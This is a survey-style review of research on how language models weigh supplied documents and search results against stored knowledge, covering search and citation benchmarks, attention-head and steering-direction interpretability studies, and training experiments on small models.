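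The size of the loss is less certain. In another comparison in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 19.3% to 15.4%. Pham and colleagues also describe o3-mini as highly vulnerable to noisy results, but its accuracy rose by 1.6 points in one comparison and fell by 2.4 in the other.

On SealQA, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were 21 points apart without search and less than 4 apart with it. Search also narrowed the gap between them on FACTS Search. The SealQA researchers tested both models after publishing the questions, and say they couldn't stop a model with web access from finding them. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, before SealQA existed, so its score without search is less likely to be inflated by exposure to the questions than its score with search.

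Pham and colleagues also conclude that unhelpful results do more damage than conflicting ones. With search, GPT-4.1 scored 18.2% on questions with unhelpful results and 22.2% on those with conflicting results, and o3 scored 30.0% and 34.7%. The percentages imply groups of 110 and 144 questions, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 lost about the same amount on both groups, 12 points on the unhelpful one and 11 on the conflicting one.

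Their claim that extra thinking can hurt is similarly hard to support. On the hardest 111 questions, o3 got 13 (11.7%), 19 (17.1%) and 16 (14.4%) right as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. The results do show that more reasoning didn't steadily improve accuracy.

SealQA overstates how often search misleads models in ordinary use, because its writers revised each question until several models failed on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout never answered any of the hardest 111 questions correctly in 10 to 15 attempts, so these models' scores of zero on that set result from how the questions were chosen.

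### Checking citations against their sources

Short answers are easy to grade, but they don't show whether a model's sources support what it writes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, another language model wrote a follow-up question, for a total of three turns. The prompts required a citation for every factual claim.

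For the first three subjects, an automatic judge picked out individual claims and searched for the source that the model had cited. It could read full web pages and PDFs, from which it selected the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words. The judge counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist as described or did not support the claim. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but it says that SimpleQA's answers should not change over time, so the claim counted as hallucinated.

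Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checked for software packages and functions that don't exist and failed the whole response if it found one. The researchers scored all 200 programming conversations but, to limit costs, only 100 in each of the other three subjects. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
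|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 had the lower average rate without search, but Claude had the lower one with search. Almost all of the change comes from the research and medical questions, on which search cut Claude's rate by more than 50 points and GPT-5.2's by about 25. On the programming questions, Claude was ahead without search but behind with it. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate there, while Claude's rose by about three points, which may be chance.

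These rates measure whether the cited sources support the claims, not how many claims were false. The rates without search are so high partly because a model without search has to write its citations from memory, and a true claim counts as unsupported if the model gets the source wrong.

Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for the research questions. Search made the models about equally good at naming real sources. The share of claims with a wrong or missing source fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

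That gap could mean that Claude reads its sources more carefully, but GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Claude more often cited encyclopedia-style pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers after reading only a summary. The medical guidelines behind the test were also PDFs, so the same problem may have affected that subject. The judge's 1,500-word limit could also have counted against GPT-5.2, because a supporting passage is easier to miss in a long paper than in a short article. A researcher might reasonably prefer a citation to the original paper, even though this test penalises it more often.

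The judge is fairly reliable. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. Random errors at the judge's rate wouldn't produce a 22-point gap. The judge ran on an OpenAI model, so any bias toward its own model family would have favoured GPT-5.2.

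Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with thinking off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Its average lead over Claude without search was only about six points, and with thinking off the two were nearly equal, at 58.8% and 60.0%. Each model used its own company's search tool, so the results with search compare combinations of model and tool. The researchers left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, and the reversal may not hold for them.

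Search makes a visible difference only when the questions are hard. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts several of the company's 2025 models on three sets of long-answer questions about well-documented subjects, and the lowest rate is 0.8%. In the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the lowest rate is 0.6%. The difference is small because the best models made almost no errors even without search.

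### The same workplace questions with and without search

A question that is hard to answer from memory can be easy to answer with a search. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) contains 480 questions on the rules and standards of 116 occupations, from actuaries to flight attendants. The answers come from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. One question is what limit veterinarians should observe for anaesthetic gas in the air. The answer, from the US workplace safety agency, is two parts per million over a period of up to an hour.

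Fifteen models answered the questions from memory, and the ten that had a web search tool answered them again with it. The scores below are for the three best models, with the search scores given as a range across the three.

| Model | Six options, from memory | Open-ended, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 50.6% |
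| **All three, with search** | 78–80% | 71–73% |

Search added at least 15 points in both formats and left the three models within about two points of each other, so ORQA shows no sign of a large reversal like the one in HalluHard. Unlike HalluHard, ORQA grades only the answer, so a model gets full credit for picking the right limit even if the page it read doesn't support every detail of its explanation.

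From memory, GPT-5.4 answered none of the questions for actuaries, sheet metal workers or game wardens correctly, though there were only three or four for each occupation. It scored 11% on the questions for flight attendants. One of these was about boarding pay after a delay at the airline GoJet, which is set out in the airline's labour agreement. Models with search did well on this question because they could find the agreement online.

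ORQA's design favours search. Every answer is on a public web page that the researchers had already found, and each question has to be clear enough to have one right answer. The researchers also dropped questions that three smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all answered correctly from memory, which lowers scores without search. Even so, the best models with search got about a fifth of the multiple-choice questions wrong. SealQA instead selects questions on which a search returns bad results. The benefit of search in everyday use probably lies between the two, but neither test shows where.

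### Deciding to search, finding the page and using it

A score with live search combines three skills. The model must recognise that it should search, find a page with the answer, and then use that page correctly.

The decision to search depends partly on whether a model can detect gaps in its stored knowledge. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented works and gave wrong answers more often about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. If the same pattern holds for search, models would be most likely to skip searching for little-known facts, where they need it most. The experiment measured only abstention, so this conclusion about search is speculative.

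With thinking turned on, GPT-5.2 abstained more, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

Searching can also be the wrong decision. DeepSeek-R1 would have done better on SealQA's unchanging facts without the search results, but the program pasted them in for every question. Pham and colleagues made a more direct comparison with GPT-4.1, which scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with pasted results and 20.5% with its built-in search tool. The built-in tool let the model write its own queries, but it may also have returned better pages, so the gain of about six points over pasted results can't be attributed to the queries alone.

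The researchers also gave four models only the documents that supported the right answer, to separate finding a page from using it. The last column applies Xia's ratio, the share of the possible benefit from search that a model obtained.

| Model | Without search | With search | Correct documents only | Share of benefit obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.6% | 12.2% | 56.7% | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.3% | 15.4% | 49.2% | −0.13 |
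| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9% | 5.9% | 33.5% | 0 |

All four models gained at least 27 points when given the right documents, but little or nothing from search. Search therefore lost most of the possible gain, either because it missed the right page or because it returned that page among misleading ones.

Another version of the test isolates the second possibility by placing one correct document among misleading ones that look relevant. When the correct document came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. A larger set of search results is more likely to include the right page, but the extra pages can reduce a weaker model's accuracy by more than the right page improves it.

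The position of the correct document made little consistent difference in this test, whereas Tao and colleagues found that models neglected the later parts of a text. The results can both hold because the model had to find a single fact in this test, while in Tao and colleagues' task it could choose which of many facts to include in an account of a topic.

Even with only the correct documents, the best of the four models answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. Some of that shortfall comes from the difficulty of the questions, which people also struggled to answer. Five researchers who hadn't helped to write SealQA each tried 50 questions, with up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% with unrestricted Google searches. When they then received five links per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, their average rose to 50.4%, and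 the best researcher scored 72%.

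## Where the choice is made inside the network

Probability measures show how much a passage changes a model's answer, but not which parts of the network cause the change. To find those parts, researchers who have the model's weights can record what each part computes, change that part, and check whether the answer changes. Nearly all of this work uses small open models, many of them from before 2025.

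### Heads, layers and the running state

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer adds to this state twice. First, a set of *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head giving some tokens more weight than others. Then a *feed-forward layer* processes each token's state separately. If $x_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

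$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is the combined output of the heads and $m_i^l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

Because each layer only adds to the state, researchers can apply that last conversion early, after any layer or to the output of a single head, and see which words score highest. This technique, called the *logit lens*, can be misleading, especially in the early layers.

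Earlier research located stored facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, but attention heads can also supply them. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that carries a country's name to the final token and can also map the name to the country's capital.

### One false capital on its way through

Suppose someone tells a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asks it what the capital is. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts like this. They switched off parts of the network a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed.

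Early in the network, feed-forward layers add information to the state at each word, so the state at "Poland" comes to hold information about Poland beyond its name. Information about the relation ("capital of") then moves to the final token, followed by information about the subject ("Poland"). From about the middle of the network onwards, attention heads at the final token bring in an answer, and this is where stored knowledge and the supplied document compete.

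When a sentence falsely names London as the capital of Poland, the word "London" supplies the false answer, but the word "Poland" helps the model recall Warsaw. In cases where the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the true one more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the true one less likely.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one naming the true capital and the other a false one. It chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it mostly copied the name from the sentence instead of recalling it. An answer that agrees with a model's memory may still come from the prompt. The same could be true of the chat models that Xie and colleagues tested with passages for and against the remembered answer.

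In 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models. In all four families, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3, a clear preference for one capital over the other became readable only in the second half of the network. They read the internal states without changing them, so this result shows where the preference becomes readable but not what causes it.

### The first edits, 2023 and 2024

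In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for single attention heads that favour one source. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, using the prompt about Poland and London with 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. For each of the model's 384 heads, they measured how much its output raised the score of the true capital relative to the false one. They then multiplied the output of the head they identified as a "memory head" by −0.7, so that it subtracted 70% of what it would normally add. The share of answers naming the false capital rose from 26% to 86%, and the share naming the true one fell from 43% to 4%.

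Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect than weakening it, raising the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it probably stores or retrieves geography rather than controlling the use of memory in general. When Yu and colleagues tested the same edit on CounterFact, a set of statements about many subjects, true and planted answers both became less common and invalid answers became more common.

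In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Attention contributed more to this outcome than the feed-forward layers, and nearly all the competition between the stored and supplied answers took place after the first five layers.

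Two heads in GPT-2 small strongly favoured the true answer, "Apple", by attending to the false word, "Google", and lowering its score rather than by raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%. In these models, a true answer may therefore result from weaker copying of the false word, even when it seems to come from a stronger memory.

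Jin and colleagues edited more heads and more models. To measure a head's importance, they ran each prompt twice, the second time with a meaningless token in place of the false capital. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing only that head's output with its output from the second run, and recorded how much the two answers' scores changed. Finally, they switched off the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use.

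Switching off the heads that favor the passage raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. Switching off the heads that favor memory raised the share of answers from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off heads found with questions about capitals also shifted answers on other subjects, but usually by less. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose by 39 points on capitals and by 14 on a set of questions with countries as answers. Jin and colleagues did not test what else the models lost when these heads were off.

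### The same edits on other prompts and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and confirmed most of the results after fixing a problem in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. With the prompts filtered correctly, the same edit raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

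Rewording the prompt had as much effect as the edit. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second, repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time without the edit. The original prompt encourages the model to repeat the sentence it has just processed, so part of what the edit suppresses is repetition. With both the question and the edit, true answers outnumbered false ones by about 16 to 1, but nearly a third of the responses gave neither.

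The edit's effect also depended on the subject. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and product names in those categories often contain the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator". After the edit, true answers outnumbered false ones in those two categories and in internet and telecoms, but false answers still outnumbered true ones in all the others.

Llama 3.1 8B was much harder to edit. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the one head that clearly favoured the false answer, and in a separate test strengthened the two that most favoured the true one. Each change raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that the choice may depend on more heads in this model, or that the logit lens missed the heads that matter.

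### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenged the idea that each attention head handles only one source. They built a test set covering six kinds of fact, including capitals, athletes' sports and company founders. Each question is asked with no passage, with one false sentence, and with a fluent false passage. Fouilhé and colleagues later used this set, under the name ParaConflict, to test their 31 models.

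In Google's Gemma 2B, Li, Chen and Tong identified the four attention heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. After a fluent passage, removing two of those four lowered the probability instead. The effect of removing one head in layer 9 went from +0.13 to −0.17. A researcher who tested only single sentences would have misjudged what that head does with longer passages.

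Edits that help separately can also partly cancel out when combined. With a fluent false passage, the probability of the right answer was 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to every later head, and some of those may then behave differently.

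Li, Chen and Tong show how such double roles could arise with a two-layer network that has one head per layer. It learns to recall facts about a subject and to copy a word that followed an earlier cue. The second head can do both jobs. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly it attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and let $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then writes the copied word and the stored fact. When a prompt calls for both, the network gives the stored fact if

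$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies. If someone removes the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and only recalls facts. Removing the second head as well, because it looked like a copying head in the original run, then destroys the recall that the edit was supposed to protect. Real models are far larger, so this shows that the problem can arise, not how often it does.

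Their remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this problem in two ways. First, it uses four examples to select a few heads that help, or do no harm, in every version of the conflict. Second, it runs the prompt twice. It saves those heads' outputs on the first run, which is unedited, and adds a scaled copy of each to the same head's output on the second, so each correction is based on what the head did in the unedited network.

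The table shows how often the models gave the true answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact. "One run" is a version of the method that skips the first, unedited run and edits the same kind of heads.

| Model | Edit | No passage | One false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Jin's method | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2B | One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
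| Gemma 2B | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Jin's method | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | One run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, Gemma 2B scored about six points lower with a fluent false passage than with no passage, and Llama 2 7B scored no lower. The facts were evidently still available inside the network, even though the unedited models almost never gave them. The heads were chosen using only the questions about capitals, so the method also carries over to other subjects.

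These results help explain the failure on Llama 3.1 8B. On the closely related Llama 3 8B, Jin's method raised the share of true answers given after one false sentence from 11% to 78%. So heads in this generation of Llama can control the answer, and Dotsinski and colleagues probably changed too few of them or picked the wrong ones.

JuICE can also push a model towards the passage. On five sets of tasks that require following the passage, it raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 43.4% to 66.8%. But someone has to choose in advance whether to favor the passage or the model's stored knowledge, and the method cannot determine whether a passage is true.

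### A single direction in the internal state

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where the model chooses between sources, rather than for the attention heads that carry each answer. Each prompt contains a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only that passage. A model passes an item only if it answers correctly under both instructions, so it can't score well by always favouring one source. After training on 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 8B passed about 90% of the items.

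They then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. Yet the passage's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to select the source and the later ones to retrieve the answer. The late preference Fouilhé and colleagues observed may therefore reflect when the network retrieves the answer rather than when it selects the source.

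To isolate the choice, Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction in the internal state after layer 16. Let $h_t$ be the state for one instruction, $h_s$ the state for the other, and $u$ a direction of length 1. The edited state is

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - (u \cdot h_t)\,u + (u \cdot h_s)\,u.$$

This replaces the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$ with the corresponding part of $h_s$ and leaves the rest of $h_t$ unchanged. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ until the replacement made the model answer as if it had received the other instruction.

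Next, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ themselves, to 6 for answering from the passage and −6 for answering from memory. The trained model passed 83% of the items, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same method worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had never trained on the task. It passed 73%, far more than with written instructions. Training on the task therefore probably didn't create the direction.

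The transfer had limits. The base model passed no items without worked examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better under the edit than with written instructions. The edit was fairly ineffective in a base model trained on the task. In all the models, it worked better when the passage stated the answer directly than when the model had to use the passage as one step in a calculation.

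Minder and colleagues used the same procedure to find working directions in Mistral 7B (version 0.3) and Gemma 2 9B. Each family needed its own direction, but within a family, the direction from the trained model also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned and base versions. This is the best evidence that different families make the choice in a similar way, though all three models are of similar size and date from 2024.

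A direction may be more reliable than a head because it captures the sum of what many heads have written, which can stay readable even when individual heads change roles from one prompt to another. But the researchers found the direction with explicit instructions, so it may partly represent following instructions. They leave its effect on other kinds of instruction to future work. They also did not test whether it explains why models follow a fluent passage more readily than a single false sentence.

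### Feed-forward layers in longer answers

In the experiments on capitals and companies, feed-forward layers played a small part in the final choice. When Minder and colleagues copied the outputs of *all* the feed-forward layers at the final token from a prompt with a different stored answer, that answer's probability reached at most 54%. Copying the attention outputs of seven layers brought it to 86%. They suggest that feed-forward layers do their recall earlier, at the words of the question, and that attention then moves the result to the final token.

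*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) found a larger role for them in longer answers. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the hallucinations in responses to retrieved passages. The passages were accurate and relevant, so a response that contradicted them or added unsupported claims had failed to use good evidence.

They gave each head a context score, based on how closely the passage words it attended to most resembled, in the network's internal state, the word the model was writing. They gave each feed-forward layer a knowledge score, which measures how much the layer changes the probabilities of the next word:

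$$P^l = \text{JSD}\bigl(q(x^{\text{mid},l}) \,\|\, q(x^l)\bigr).$$

Here $q$ stands for the word probabilities from the logit lens, $x^{\text{mid},l}$ and $x^l$ are the states just before and just after the feed-forward layer, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Hallucinated responses had lower context scores than sound ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers. The heads had usually attended to the right part of the passage, but the network lost the information afterwards. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge and override what the heads have copied.

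The knowledge score is an indirect measure because it counts any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the next word, including changes of grammar or style. Minder and colleagues suggest that these layers also convert information into a form that later layers can use. To test for a causal link, Sun, Zang and colleagues disturbed the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward layers while the model processed sound responses. This reduced the probability of those responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. The copying heads and late feed-forward layers therefore affect whether the model produces a sound response, but the test didn't show that they caused the original hallucinations.

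The two sets of results can both be right. A model can take a one-word answer from the prompt, but when it writes a paragraph, it has hundreds of chances to continue with something plausible from its weights. The methods also differ. ReDeEP averages its scores over every word of a long response, while the other experiments examine how a model arrives at a single short answer.

### Open models and closed families

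An edit that changes the answer while everything else stays the same is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between follow rates and model size. But it shows the cause only for the model, prompts and kind of answer tested. The attention head in Yu's experiment failed on other subjects, two of the heads in Gemma 2B reversed their effect with longer passages, and rewording alone could reverse Qwen3-14B's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues extended the readings to newer models, but readings can't confirm that the older edits would work on them.

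These findings don't explain why GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently to the same false sentence, because outside researchers can't inspect or edit those models' internal states. Gemma and Gemini come from the same company, but a direction in Gemma 2 9B is not evidence of how Gemini is built. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick are better candidates for this kind of study because their weights are public and both often followed a passage even when told to use their own knowledge. Researchers could check whether that instruction fails to move the internal state along a direction like Minder's, or whether it moves the state but later layers still retrieve the passage's answer.

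Finding a similar mechanism in two model families wouldn't explain why one follows supplied passages more often by default, because that depends on the values of their weights. Developers can change how often a model follows passages by training it further, which changes the weights, or by adjusting its output probabilities without changing the weights.

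## How training sets the balance

Model families differ in their training text, design and later training, so comparing finished models can't show which difference matters. To find a cause, researchers train several versions of a model that differ in only one way. Doing this with a leading commercial model would cost far too much, so nearly all experiments use small networks or start from an existing open model.

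### Repetition, errors and rare facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Several differently worded paragraphs gave each person's birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. During training, the researchers regularly tested the network's ability to recall facts about people it had trained on, to read facts about new people from a passage, and to answer questions about familiar people after a passage that gave different facts about them.

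When each document contained one paragraph about a person, the network learned to recall facts from training but not to read them from the text it was given. In a second version, each document contained two paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The network could now predict the second mention of a fact by copying the first, and it learned to read first and to recall later. But when a passage was altered to contradict a stored fact, the network consistently followed the passage, even if it had stored the fact with high confidence.

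Ordinary text contains mistakes, so Kim and colleagues then gave each fact in a document's first paragraph a 1% chance of being wrong. As recall improved, the network switched from following the altered passages to answering from memory. Their explanation is that errors limit how often copying can be right, so recall becomes the better strategy once it is more accurate than copying. With the switch, the network also became much worse at reading facts about people it had never encountered.

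Rare facts largely prevented that loss. In the last version, a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, much as words do in English. The table shows how accurately the network read facts about new people at the end of training.

| Chance that a fact is wrong | All people equally common | A few common, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

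The network couldn't rely on memory for the rare people, so it still had to use the passage. By the end of training, it answered from memory about the most common people and from the passage about the rarest, the same pattern seen in conflict tests with famous and obscure facts. Uneven frequencies weren't enough to produce this pattern without the errors. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had earlier found that skewed data let a single network both store information in its weights and learn from its context, but it used a classification task instead of text.

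Kim and colleagues warn that developers who remove repetition and balance their training text too thoroughly may weaken a model's ability to use both stored knowledge and supplied documents. Developers filter their text differently, which could explain some of the differences between model families. The exact percentages mean little outside the experiment, though, because a small network learning four kinds of fact is very different from a commercial model. The best evidence that the pattern carries over comes from saved copies of Pythia at different stages of its training. Pythia also learned to read answers from a passage before it learned to recall facts, and it shifted from the passage towards memory as training went on, with the largest models shifting furthest. Nobody varied Pythia's training text, so these results can't show whether the sequence had the same cause.

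### Tracing answers to a real corpus

Researchers can use the nanochat models to check the effect of frequency on real text, because all of the models' initial training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. *NanoKnow* searched 97 million of these pages for the answer to each question in two standard sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, then used a language model to check whether the pages it found answered the question or merely contained the same words. It found answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered only about 1% of the remaining questions correctly from memory, which suggests that the search missed few answers.

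In closed-book tests, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on answers that appeared in more than 50 pages as on answers that appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, got almost nothing right, however often the answer appeared. Supplying a passage weakened the effect of frequency but didn't remove it.

Having facts in the training text was also associated with better answers from supplied passages. When given SQuAD's own passages, one of the 1.9-billion-weight models correctly answered 68.6% of the questions whose answers were in FineWeb-Edu and 55.3% of the others. Some of that gap comes from wording, because it shrank from 13 points to 6 when a language model graded the answers instead of a program looking for an exact match. Stored knowledge may not explain all of the remaining gap, because the facts weren't randomly assigned to the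 training text, and subjects that appear often on educational pages could be easier to read about.

### Longer text in training

If a network learns to copy when it can, training it on longer documents might make it store less, because they give it more to copy from. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) makes this argument and tests it in two ways.

First, they trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of books. They varied only the context window (the length of text a model can process at once), from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. At all four model sizes, accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell.

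This is weaker evidence about stored facts than it looks, because scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that mostly don't test factual recall, peaked at the same window. The best window also depended on the length of the test text. It was 512 tokens for sentences averaging 28 tokens, and 8,192 for Wikipedia excerpts averaging 504. The closed-book questions averaged 65 tokens, so the models with long windows may have done worse partly because the questions were much shorter than their training text.

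In the second test, Uzunoglu and colleagues held length constant and trained five Qwen3 models further on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the right subject. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when all eight were relevant instead of none. The last column shows how much the gap grew between a model's accuracy with documents that support the right answer and its accuracy with documents that support a wrong one.

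| Model | Accuracy with no documents | Gap between supporting and misleading documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −5.4 | +42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | −6.3 | +18.0 |

Including relevant documents in training made the models better at using supporting documents but also much easier to mislead. Their closed-book accuracy fell only a little, and the fall for the 8-billion-weight model could be chance. This training therefore affected which source the models followed more than what they knew.

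In three of the smaller models, the researchers also restricted which parts of the network training could change. Training only the feed-forward layers improved answers without documents and reduced the damage from misleading documents. Training only the attention heads had the opposite effect. This fits the evidence that attention carries information from the passage to the answer. The researchers got this result by changing the training rather than editing a finished network.

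They also offer a short proof that longer context *permits* a model to store less. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below $\rho$ when the model can use $k$ tokens of context. If $m$ is larger than $k$, then

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho),$$

because a model with the longer context could always ignore the additional text and do what the other one does. The proof doesn't say that training will actually find the solution that stores less.

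Among released models, the long-context versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 3 did significantly worse than their short-context versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. That fits the hypothesis, but the long-context versions had also gone through additional training, so the context window isn't the only difference. No one has run the controlled experiment on models close to the size of commercial ones, whose context windows now often reach a million tokens.

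### A change of design with the weights fixed

Developers can also shift the balance without further training. Most models use a method called RoPE to represent how far apart two tokens are. Very long distances are rare in training, so models handle them poorly. A modified method, STRING, replaces the longest distances with shorter ones that were more common in training.

*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with both methods. STRING raised accuracy on questions whose answers were in the documents but not in the model's memory. It lowered accuracy on questions the model could answer from memory when the documents looked relevant but didn't help. It also lowered accuracy when the documents were unrelated to the question, because the models took answers from them anyway. The question sets were small (200 items in most cases, 93 in one),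 but the weights and questions were the same in both runs, so this is unusually direct evidence of a tradeoff within one model.

Ordinary long-context tests would not reveal that drawback. In the standard one, needle in a haystack, a model has to find an invented fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. All three models that Fu and colleagues tested this way scored above 98%. Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid version that requires recall as well. In a typical question, the model has to name the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The text states that person's favourite thing, but the model has to remember who wrote the book. The table shows average scores with no decoys and with three decoys, which are similar facts about other people.

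| Model | No decoys | Three decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.2 | 98.9 |

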